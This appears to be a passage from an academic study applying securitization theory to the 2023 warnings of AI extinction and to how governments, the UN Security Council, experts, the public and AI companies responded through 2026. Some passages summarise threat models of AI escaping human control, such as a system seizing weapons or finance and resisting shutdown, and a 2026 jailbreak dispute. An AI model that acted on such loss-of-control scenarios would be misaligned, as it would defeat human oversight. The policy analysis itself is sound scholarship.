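Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not think the domestic duties needed securitization. They observe that companies in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries already face such requirements, so the duties could easily be part of "normal politics". This is hard to reconcile with their classification of the order as risk-based securitization. They could reply that the order's language made AI a security issue even though its main requirement for companies was routine. But the requirement matters more than the language for classifying the government's response.

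The demand was light by the standards of those industries. A drug company needs permission before it sells a new medicine, whereas an AI company had to file reports, and the reporting duties gave officials no power to stop it from training or releasing a model. Biden wanted to address the risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits, as officials do when they weigh competing goods.

The timing was still somewhat precautionary. Drug and aviation rules mostly grew stricter after people had died, but Biden imposed these duties before any comparable disaster. Outside estimates put even GPT-4 below the general threshold, so he was mostly regulating models that did not exist yet. The lower threshold for biology comes closest to a safety margin, because it covered much smaller models in the field where a mistake could be worst. On balance, the reporting duties look like ordinary regulation imposed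 unusually early.

A government can also want the same information for other reasons. Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed one of his own in June 2026 that seeks early access to the most advanced models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order explicitly rules out licensing or advance approval, and another part deals with securing military networks. A government might ask to see a model before its release out of precaution, fear of foreign attackers or curiosity about a new industry, so the reporting duties alone cannot show which of these motives Biden had.

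### Britain's institute

Britain offers the best evidence of an actual change during 2023. In April Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI to find uses for AI in public services, strengthen Britain's own capabilities and work on safety. By November the technology ministry had kept the first two tasks, and the safety team had become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The pause letter came out a month before the taskforce, and the extinction statement came out between the taskforce's announcement and the institute's founding. This order fits the view that the warnings moved British policy towards safety, although Sunak also hoped to make Britain a centre of AI research.

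The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), takes up the scientists' concern more directly than Biden's order did. It gives the institute the task of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Officials wrote that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, perhaps with catastrophic and permanent consequences. They made loss of control one of four priorities for testing, along with misuse, harm to society and the strength of the safeguards companies build into their systems.

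In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She also hoped that the institute would move the discussion from the speculative and philosophical towards the scientific and empirical. Barquet and colleagues saw the same shift in their four cities, where officials turned climate change into a technical subject. Donelan used the word "existential" only for the benefits of AI.

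The institute was not exceptional in the theory's sense, because it suspended no rule and forced no one to do anything. It is harder to tell whether it was precaution or ordinary politics. The government spent public money on the risks even though Donelan admitted that the existence of some of them was contentious, which suggests precaution. It also promised to continue the funding until the end of the decade if the need remained, which fits Corry's expectation that risk politics is long-term. But the initial £100 million was equal to only half a percent of the £20 billion Britain planned to spend on research and development the following year, and governments often pay for research into dangers that may turn out to be minor.

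The institute also could not make anyone else more cautious. It was not a regulator, it would not certify any system as safe, and it took no responsibility for decisions about releasing models. Companies had pledged to give the taskforce early access to their systems, and the government hoped they would extend that access to the institute, but sharing information remained voluntary. The scientists at Ditchley had asked for much stronger checks.

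A defender of the riskification argument can answer that governments have to understand a risk before they can govern it. British officials said much the same, and expected the institute's findings to inform later regulation. On that view, riskification in Britain only began in 2023 and would be complete once the tests led to rules with a safety margin. But the argument then has the same weakness as the case for an incomplete macrosecuritization, because the step that would prove it has not happened yet. In 2023 the institute's testers could have warned ministers and the company about a dangerous model, but they could not have delayed its release.

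## The argument that the warnings failed with their key audiences

Scientists had warned of extinction, and some of them had asked for a halt. The British government responded with an institute that could test models but not delay them. A sceptic will see this as a polite refusal and classify the warnings of 2023 as a failed securitization, because they did not persuade the people who needed to accept them.

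MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) comes closest to this reading, though it does not use securitization theory. MacCarthy argues that politicians were embarrassed to endorse what sounded like science fiction but afraid to dismiss it. They settled on "AI safety", a phrase vague enough to let them work on cyberattacks and disinformation while reassuring people who feared extinction. If this is right, governments appeared to accept part of the claim but did not.

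Reconstructed from the theory, the full argument has three premises:

1. The warnings needed the acceptance of certain audiences, above all governments that could restrain AI companies, but also the experts and voters who influence governments.
2. Those audiences rejected either the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival or the exceptional measures that some of the signatories wanted.
3. A securitizing move fails if an audience it needs rejects the claim or the measures.

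The third premise sounds like a definition that anyone could accept, but scholars of securitization disagree about it.

### Acceptance or action

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, points out that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave conflicting accounts of what securitization requires within a few pages. They define it by an existential threat, emergency action and the breaking of rules. But they also write that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure as long as someone argues that the threat exists, and a little later they say the audience decides whether securitization succeeds. Floyd reconciles these passages by interpreting them to mean that a securitization exists once the audience accepts the threat, but succeeds only when extraordinary measures follow.

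Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, separates acceptance from action differently, by dividing securitization into two stages. In the identification stage, an audience agrees that something is a security threat, and in the mobilization stage, an audience agrees to extraordinary measures against it. Roe's example is Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The public could give Tony Blair moral support by agreeing that Iraq was a threat, but Roe considers parliament's formal support for the war more important. Hundreds of thousands of people marched through London against the war that February, but Blair went ahead after the House of Commons backed it by 412 votes to 149 on 18 March. Had he lost the vote, he would have failed at mobilization even if every member of parliament had agreed that Saddam Hussein was dangerous.

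British law did not require that vote, since the government can send troops into action on its own authority. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article from the Israeli research institute INSS, distinguishes legal audiences, whose consent the state's rules require, from political audiences, which matter because the people involved believe they do. Blair evidently believed that he needed the Commons' approval. The scientists of 2023 had to persuade mostly political audiences, which are harder to identify and rarely vote on what they have heard.

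Mark Salter complained in 2011 that securitization theory had no coherent model of failure. In the original theory, a securitizing move can fail because the speaker words it badly, the issue does not lend itself to securitization, or the audience rejects it. Salter's own test of success is strict. As Floyd summarizes it, the audience must accept both the threat and the emergency measures after a public debate, and someone must gain new powers as a result.

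Salter's example of failed securitization is Total Information Awareness, an American military programme that would have searched huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. According to INSS, Salter distinguishes elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings, each with its own way of persuading people. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported the programme, but the Senate rejected it in 2003, less than two years after the attacks of 11 September. The senators hardly doubted that terrorists threatened the country, but they still refused this measure against them.

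Floyd would drop the audience as a test of success. In Floyd's revised theory, a securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat, the actor or someone under their orders then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by citing that threat. The new behaviour can be ordinary. People who cannot act on a threat themselves make only "securitizing requests". By this standard, the scientists who warned about AI in 2023 made requests, and only a government or another body able to act could turn them into a securitization.

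Rishi Sunak may have accepted the warnings. In an October 2023 speech he quoted the extinction statement and announced the AI Safety Institute as part of his response to the risks. He also told listeners that the danger was not something to lose sleep over. Floyd's theory does not require an existential threat or an exceptional measure, so the institute could count as a small success under it. But that standard is too low for a claim about the end of humanity, since a voluntary testing programme can meet it, and Sunak's reassurance suggests that even he was not asking people to treat the danger as an emergency.

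### The cases nobody studies

According to Ruzicka's *Failed Securitization* (2019), researchers have studied successful securitizations almost exclusively, partly because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde told them that these were the interesting ones. This leaves little to compare 2023 with. Studying only successes is a familiar error in research design, because it can't show whether the supposed causes of success, such as famous speakers, were also present in cases that failed. Ruzicka suspects that many securitizing moves fail, perhaps most of them, but there are no systematic data. The attention that the AI warnings attracted is therefore a poor reason to expect that they succeeded.

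Ruzicka gives four reasons why a move might fail. The speaker may not know how to talk about security in a particular setting. An accusation of witchcraft, for example, would no longer alarm anyone in Salem. The speaker may lack authority with the audience. The object may be hard to present as a threat, as when Barack Obama called for the abolition of nuclear weapons while overseeing a massive upgrade of the American arsenal. Or the audience may refuse to accept the claim, as in 2014, when many Liberians disbelieved official warnings about Ebola because they assumed their government was lying.

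The Liberian example is relevant to AI because several of the people who warned about extinction ran companies building the technology, and critics suspected them of advertising its power. Listeners who distrust a speaker can dismiss a warning without considering the danger.

Ruzicka also describes how opponents are likely to phrase a refusal. They may say that the matter is not a security issue, that the real security issue is something else, or that other security issues have to come first. Some will attack the speaker instead. Delegates and critics used all of these answers against the AI warnings, but some are weaker refusals than others, since someone who thinks that other dangers come first may still believe in this one.

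Roe's two stages are the best standard for the argument because they show where an audience refused. An audience that denies the danger stops a securitizing move at identification, and one that accepts the danger but declines the remedy stops it at mobilization. An audience that nobody asked has not refused at either stage.

### The Security Council in July 2023

The Security Council's debate of 18 July 2023 is the best record of how states responded to the warnings, because 15 governments spoke about AI at the same meeting. The Council is also the only body that can impose binding measures on all UN members to maintain peace and security, so it is the closest thing to an audience with the legal power to act on a claim that humanity is under threat.

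Britain called the meeting and sent the other members guiding questions beforehand. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes questions about how members could promote safe AI while seizing its opportunities for development, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could monitor the risk that AI might worsen conflicts. None of these questions required a delegate to decide whether AI might wipe out humanity.

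Two of the invited speakers nevertheless put that claim to the Council. According to the verbatim record, UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the warnings of AI's own creators about "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He said that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations, and welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further and told the members that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, but he asked them only to consider a working group. The third guest, Jack Clark of Anthropic, spoke about misuse, unpredictability and the need for better tests. He did not mention extinction, although his company's chief executive had signed the extinction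 statement seven weeks earlier.

None of the 15 members used the word either. Only two used "existential". Ecuador's delegate applied it to the use of robots in war, although he also asked whether AI would "serve us rather than destroy us". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister gave the most direct answer. He accepted that AI might have catastrophic outcomes and said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Mozambique's support for a treaty was therefore conditional, and it had not yet accepted that the threat was existential.

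Russia came closest to rejecting the warnings outright. Its delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace and security "somewhat artificial" and said that experts would probably need years to determine what the risks were. He opposed any supranational body to oversee AI and argued that the main danger came from unscrupulous Western powers, not from the technology. By Sears's definition, Russia was one of the three great powers whose agreement a macrosecuritization needs. But it owed that status mainly to its nuclear weapons, and its companies were far behind the leaders in AI research in 2023, so a limit on the most advanced systems could have worked for some time without Russia.

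The Brazilian delegate used the theory's own vocabulary, warning members "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Security Council. He thought it premature to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, because most of its effects would come from peaceful uses, and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana's delegate also wanted the wider membership involved. Both still took the risks seriously. The Brazilian called for a stern warning about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, and the Ghanaian spoke of risks to "our common humanity". They objected, reasonably, to a forum in which five countries have a veto. People can also believe in the danger and still prefer ordinary politics, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do when they argue that effective regulation depends on bringing AI into conventional politics without systematically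 securitizing it.

The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, wanted the Council to balance the benefits of AI against its risks. He listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but did not mention any danger to humanity's survival.

Zhang Jun, speaking for China, wanted humankind to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", which was closer to the scientists' fears than most of the speeches were. He also accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology to preserve their own dominance.

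Other members mentioned the extreme claim and moved on. Albania's delegate attributed talk of risks to civilization to "more alarmist" people, then spent most of his speech on discrimination, disinformation and weapons. The Emirati minister wanted common rules "before it is too late", but also warned against overregulation. After two hours and ten minutes the British chair closed the meeting without a vote or a joint statement.

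The debate is strong evidence that the Council did not accept the claim, but much weaker evidence that the Council rejected it, since nobody drafted a resolution and the British questions concerned other matters. Most members responded favourably to a more moderate question about misuse and conflict. In Roe's scheme, they identified a different threat from the one in the extinction statement, and they had no proposed measure to mobilize behind.

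### Experts who objected

Experts openly rejected the claim in 2023. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that its signatories were ignoring harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world. MacCarthy later made a complaint similar to Gebru and Bender's, calling speculative risks a distraction from real ones such as cyberattacks and AI helping amateurs make biological weapons. In Ruzicka's terms, this is the answer that the real security issue is something else.

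These critics did not speak for the whole field. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. The median answer was 5% in the main version of the question. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the survey would not have produced these numbers if the profession had rejected the claim.

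Signatures are also a poor measure of how many experts accepted that AI was an existential emergency, because at least one signatory did not. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement but had second thoughts two days after it came out. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) still thought that catastrophic risks from AI and robots deserved concern, but he expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

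The distraction argument is also hard to use as evidence that the warnings failed, because talk of extinction can distract politicians only if they listen to it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* complains that they did listen. It notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not include the collapse of society among the risks of AI, whereas von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement by September 2023. Guo and Zhang, who are not campaigning against anyone, likewise describe stories of existential risk as securitizing moves that mobilise political attention, institutional authority and resources for regulation.

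The critics' complaints are evidence that the claim divided experts but also that it reached politicians. AlgorithmWatch probably overstates its effect on politicians, since von der Leyen followed the quotation with an offer of supercomputers for start-ups. Still, anyone who cites the critics' objections as evidence that the warnings failed must also account for the political attention that provoked them.

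### What the public thought

Opinion polls count most clearly against the second premise, at least in the United States. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In May a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilization, while 22% disagreed. Concern had changed little by mid-2025, when YouGov's figure was 43%. The Pew Research Center, which asks a more general question, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023 and 50% in June 2025.

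Support for restrictions on AI was higher than concern about extinction. YouGov found in April 2023 that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the spring of 2025, 80% told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be built, or should not be built until it was proven safe. The institute had organised the pause letter and wanted this answer, so its figure deserves more caution than the others, but it also shows majority support.

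In Roe's scheme, people normally agree about the threat before they agree about the means. The polling fits this poorly, because 69% of Americans supported a pause but only 46% were worried about extinction. Many therefore supported a pause without that worry, perhaps because they were thinking of their jobs, fraud or their children's homework. A politician who imposed a pause in 2023 would have had the public's support for the measure without its belief in the threat, and it is not obvious that this should count as the public accepting a securitizing move.

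Respondents also gave up nothing by saying they favoured a pause, and hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked Americans in 2023 about the country's most important problem. People may agree with a warning for years without changing their vote over it, as they did with nuclear war. Wæver's account of Eastern Europe in 1989 suggests another reason for caution, since the decisive audience there was the elite. The polls show that the American public did not reject the warnings, but they do not show that its agreement was much help to anyone who had to win a vote in Congress.

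### The companies that received the letter

Floyd notes that in the philosophy of language, the audience of a speech act is the person to whom the speaker addresses it. The signatories of the pause letter addressed "all AI labs", which makes the labs the only audience of 2023 that received a specific demand and whose response can be checked against it. None of the leading labs announced the six-month halt the letter demanded.

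Sam Altman responded in April, saying that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for a while. When Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement in May, they accepted the threat in the strongest terms anyone used that year, but they declined to pause, which was the only exceptional measure anyone had asked of them.

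The company heads' refusal to pause is a failure at the stage of mobilization, and a clearer one than any in the Security Council record. It resembles the Senate's treatment of Total Information Awareness, where agreement about the danger did not save the programme. The analogy is limited because the senators were refusing to give power to somebody else, while the company heads were refusing to restrain themselves. Each company head could also say that a pause by one company would only help its competitors. A private firm's refusal may show that the firm was the wrong audience for such a request.

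No government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted as a fallback, but it is hard to say whether any refused to. The British government published a policy paper on regulating AI one week after the letter, but it must have written most of the paper beforehand. No national legislature seems to have voted on a moratorium in 2023, and since nobody with power had adopted the proposal, ministers did not have to explain why they were ignoring it.

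Indifference counts as failure on the stricter definitions, because no extraordinary measure followed the warnings. Salter's test would certainly not be met, since no government had a public debate over a moratorium that ended with new powers for anyone. But to argue that the warnings failed *with their audiences* is to claim that particular people considered the claim or the remedy and rejected it, not just that nothing happened. Being ignored and being rejected leave those who issued a warning in the same position, but only a rejection shows what the audience thought.

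### Washington and Paris in 2025

Two events in early 2025 support the argument that key audiences rejected the warnings. On 20 January, hours after taking office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting duties for developers of the largest models. In February, France hosted the third AI summit, which it had renamed the AI Action Summit and shifted towards investment.

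In Paris people did reject the threat itself. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, wrote in his RUSI commentary that delegates heard this from the opening address onwards. The organisers relegated the international report commissioned at Bletchley to a back room, and people who wanted to present work on security threats had to find space in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme included no follow-up from companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

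Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that the United States had insisted that the summit's statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If the report is accurate, this was an explicit refusal, though the other two items suggest that the new administration was excluding subjects it disliked rather than making a considered judgement about extinction. JD Vance, the vice president, then told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that worrying about it would not win the future. He did not argue that the danger was unreal, so his answer was closer to Ruzicka's third kind of refusal, in which something else has to come first.

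The refusal of Britain and the United States to sign the final statement may even be evidence that the warnings had not failed, because the statement said almost nothing about extreme risks. Transformer quotes Stuart Russell, who had signed all the main warnings of 2023, calling that omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". MacCarthy wanted existential risk off the agenda for good and regretted that the two countries had not signed, because their signatures would have helped to keep it off. The British government had not rejected the threat. It complained that the text did not do enough to address harder questions of national security, and its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs.

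Leaders also stopped discussing risks less extreme than extinction. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compared later statements by the G7, a group of rich democracies, with earlier ones. In 2025 the G7's leaders worried mainly about power grids and about people being left out of the technological revolution. They no longer mentioned biological threats or fraud using fake videos, both of which governments had treated as real dangers at Bletchley. If leaders had examined the warnings of 2023 and rejected only the extreme ones, they would have kept the others. They dropped nearly the whole subject, which looks more like a loss of interest in risk at a time when they were competing for investment.

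### Refusal and reversal

The events of 2025 show what several governments thought that year, but they are evidence about 2023 only if the audience was still the same. In Washington it was not, because a new administration had taken over. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, complaints that are unrelated to extinction.

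A reversal may be desecuritization, which presupposes that an earlier audience accepted the claim. If every reversal proved that the original audience had rejected the claim, we would have to conclude that France never securitized the Islamic State group, because it ended its state of emergency in 2017. A later government's decision does not by itself show whether an earlier government accepted the claim.

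The revocation does show, however, that the order lacked legislative backing in 2023. Trump could cancel it by himself because Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so its reporting duties never had the formal support that Roe considers crucial. Blair's opponents could not have undone the vote of March 2003 so easily. A defender of the argument can therefore say that the American securitizing move, if there was one, had stopped short of the legislature in 2023 and that its weakness only became visible later. That is a fair point about how shallow the acceptance was, but it does not show that Congress rejected the move, because Congress had not voted on it.

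France's shift is harder to explain by an election, because Emmanuel Macron was president both when his country endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and when the head of his summit dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Either his government changed its mind within 15 months or it had never taken the extreme claim seriously. Evidence from 2023 supports the second possibility. In November, a few weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead, although all three had just acknowledged that such models might cause catastrophic harm.

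This episode supports the argument that the warnings failed better than anything said in Paris does. Three governments accepted a milder version of the danger, considered a measure against it and rejected it. They did not get their way entirely, since the negotiators agreed in December on extra duties for the most capable models. But the rules the three governments opposed were ordinary product regulation, far weaker than a moratorium. They would almost certainly have refused to halt the training of the most powerful systems if anyone able to put a halt to a vote had proposed one.

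## How the verdict changes with the text, the audience and the date

France, Germany and Italy left an unusually clear record of refusal in 2023 over the AI Act. Most of the other evidence from that year is more ambiguous, and supporters of all three labels can use it. A good example is the speech Rishi Sunak gave at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit.

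### One speech, three readings

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed dangers from biological weapons to fraud before turning to the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent system. He quoted the extinction statement and immediately told people not to lose sleep over the danger. He added that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because the developers themselves were giving the warning. He announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed an expert panel modelled on the one for climate science, but declined to "rush to regulate", as a point of principle. Much of the rest of the speech was about supercomputers, visas and new medicines.

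The government published three papers with the speech. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (UK Government, 2023), officials wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose one, a system would have to gain control of something like weapons or finance and then defeat every attempt to stop it. In the main discussion paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, officials called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They marked both papers as not government policy. The third, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and dealt mostly with criminals, terrorists and hackers.

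| Label | Passages that support it | Passages it must explain away | Fact that would decide the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete macrosecuritization | The quotation about extinction; the admission that nobody can rule out an existential threat; the invitation to China | The advice not to lose sleep; the refusal to rush to regulate; the remark that only nation states can keep their people safe | Whether Britain was willing to propose a limit on training that would bind its own laboratories |
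| Riskification | The new institute; the argument for acting on unlikely dangers; the safeguards listed in Annex A | The presumption in favour of innovation; the lack of any duty on companies; the comparison with nuclear war | What ministers would have done if testers had found a dangerous model and its developer had insisted on releasing it |
| Failed securitization | The reassurance; the refusal to rush to regulate; the doubts of many experts | The quotation about extinction; the institute and its funding; the call for leaders to act | Whether anyone asked ministers for a halt or a compulsory limit, and what they answered |

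Sunak's reassurance that people need not lose sleep "right now" is compatible with the first label, because a prime minister may take a danger seriously without wanting a panic. His emphasis on protecting the British public is harder to reconcile with it. He used the word "humanity" once but spoke five times of keeping "you", the British public, safe. Britain could have made a sacrifice for humanity's sake by limiting companies like Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If early British drafts of the Bletchley Declaration asked for such a limit, the case for an incomplete macrosecuritization would be much stronger.

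The strongest single passage for the riskification reading is Sunak's argument that leaders had to act on the worst risks, however uncertain and unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. This is close to a textbook statement of precaution. Annex A also contains measures that would fit this reading, such as compulsory reports on large training runs, required safety assessments and tripwires that shut a system down when it misbehaves. But Sunak adopted none of the compulsory ones. He applied precaution to research but not to law, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Under the precautionary principle, incomplete understanding is not a reason to delay regulation.

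The papers also contain a claim that suits neither of these labels and is closer to ordinary politics. In the discussion paper, officials wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which would permanently deny people its benefits. In Annex B, they warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could have a similar effect. They were treating the promise of AI as the thing to protect and public fear as one of the dangers. Sunak's advice about sleep may therefore have been part of the policy, and not just a softer tone.

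Whether "failed securitization" fits depends on what Sunak was refusing. The extinction statement called for making the risk a priority, and he had accepted that if his claim to be spending more on AI safety than any other country is the measure. He more plausibly rejected the pause letter. But when journalists asked about regulation after the speech, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*, he defended the British habit of encouraging innovation and repeated that it was hard to regulate what one did not understand. This is a reason to delay regulation in general, and it does not show whether he had ever considered stopping the largest training runs.

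### Choosing the text and the audience

Journalists described the same speech quite differently. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) led with extinction, while City A.M. led with the refusal to rush. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* put "nothing to lose sleep over" in its first sentence, but also reported experts' complaints that he had dwelt too much on speculative catastrophes. Although none of them misquoted him, a researcher who sampled press coverage, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did for the United States, could get either a threat text or a policy text, depending on the outlets sampled.

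The choice of occasion matters as much. In June, two weeks after the extinction statement, Sunak (2023) opened his *PM London Tech Week speech* by telling an industry audience that Britain must act quickly to remain one of the world's tech capitals. Anyone who classified only that opening would call it ordinary economic policy.

The words "threat" and "risk" in the October papers can mislead, because Annex B defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". Under that definition, a terrorist with a chatbot is a threat, but a runaway system that kills everyone by accident is only a risk. Corry would call the runaway system a threat because it causes the harm directly. A program that counted the two words in British documents would therefore tend to classify extinction as a risk, regardless of how the officials viewed it.

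The same paper has a scale on which "highly unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 20%. The experts in Annex A probably did not mean that by the phrase, because officials later in the annex wrote of "very low likelihood". But a reader who applied the scale would think the experts were describing an alarming chance of catastrophe.

The best way to limit this problem is to give most weight to the passages in which speakers commit to something. For Sunak, this means giving more weight to the institute and the refusal to regulate than to the quotation about extinction and the reassurance. A defender of macrosecuritization could object that a prime minister who repeats a claim about extinction gives it an authority that scientists cannot, whatever he does next. This is true, and securitization theory is about speech. But what the speaker wanted permission to do also matters in the theory, and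 Sunak asked for very little.

Sunak's position also makes the audience hard to specify, because he was both audience and speaker. The scientists were addressing people like him, who could act on their warnings, and he accepted that the danger deserved attention. In his own speech, he asked the British public to stay calm and the governments invited to Bletchley to agree on the nature of the risks. The speech can therefore be evidence both that the scientists' move partly succeeded and that Sunak barely made one of his own.

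Other audiences responded differently. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, published a reaction from researchers cited in the discussion paper, who rejected the idea of an existential threat and said it distracted from genuine problems. According to Sunak, the leading AI companies had given Britain privileged access to their models. They had accepted inspection, which is less than the pause letter's signatories had asked of them.

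If the civil service is the audience that matters, that audience was warier of the developers than the prime minister was. Sunak treated the developers' warnings as a reason to believe in the danger, but officials wrote in Annex A that the need to attract investment was highly likely to influence what people in the industry said about the power of their models.

### From December 2023 to February 2025

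At the end of December 2023, it was too early to conclude from the British evidence that the warnings had failed. The summit had taken place less than two months earlier, the next one was planned and the institute had hardly started work. "Incomplete" described the situation well, and so did "riskification", provided that the tests would eventually lead to rules.

By February 2025 both descriptions had become harder to defend. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the organisers of the Paris summit had sidelined extreme risks. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK Government made national security and protection from crime the founding principles of Britain's approach. The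 press release lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse as dangers, all of which involve people misusing AI, and does not mention loss of control. Kyle (2025) gave the same kinds of example ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

The referent object in this text is clearly the nation. Kyle wanted to protect British citizens and those of Britain's allies, whereas the institute's founders had also written about humanity. But Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government had changed only its description of the work. Rachovitsa is more sceptical and points out that the institute also removed references to "societal impacts" from its public material. Britain and the United States also suggested renaming the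 international network of safety institutes, but the network rejected the proposal.

A researcher who stopped in February 2025 would also miss the annual speech on threats that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave that October. According to the House of Lords Library, he mentioned AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", while stressing that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. The press release had left out this fear, but the head of a national security agency was now raising it, so the idea remained in British government after the turn from safety to security.

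The argument that the warnings failed is strongest as of February 2025, when there had been many recent refusals and few new measures, but that date is a poor one for judging whether the warnings had any lasting effect.

### The events of 2026

In 2026 the American government took up the dangers of AI again, after the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence.

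Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Biden's 2023 definition also included models that might escape human control, a criterion that Trump's test lacks.

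The referent object is the nation. Trump wrote of defending the country and of "global AI dominance", and did not use the words "humanity" or "extinction". The measure is also not exceptional, because it is voluntary. According to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, which it said would be overreach.

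**The withdrawal of two models.** Ten days later the administration went much further with an export control order, described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Officials had given no written details of their concern. Anthropic understood that it involved a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

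This order is the best candidate in the period for an extraordinary measure against advanced AI. The government acted suddenly and partly in secret, and Anthropic complained that the government had not followed a transparent process set by law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. But export controls are an established power, so the exceptional part was how officials used them.

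The order affected users worldwide, but its purpose was national. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might misuse such models. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that they had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At Bletchley, governments had used "alignment" to describe AI that follows human intent.

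Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would look for ways such a national measure might lead to wider cooperation. One possible way is Anthropic's agreement to let federal authorities test new models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic hoped this could become a template for global coordination, but so far that is only one company's hope, expressed while it was repairing its relations with the government.

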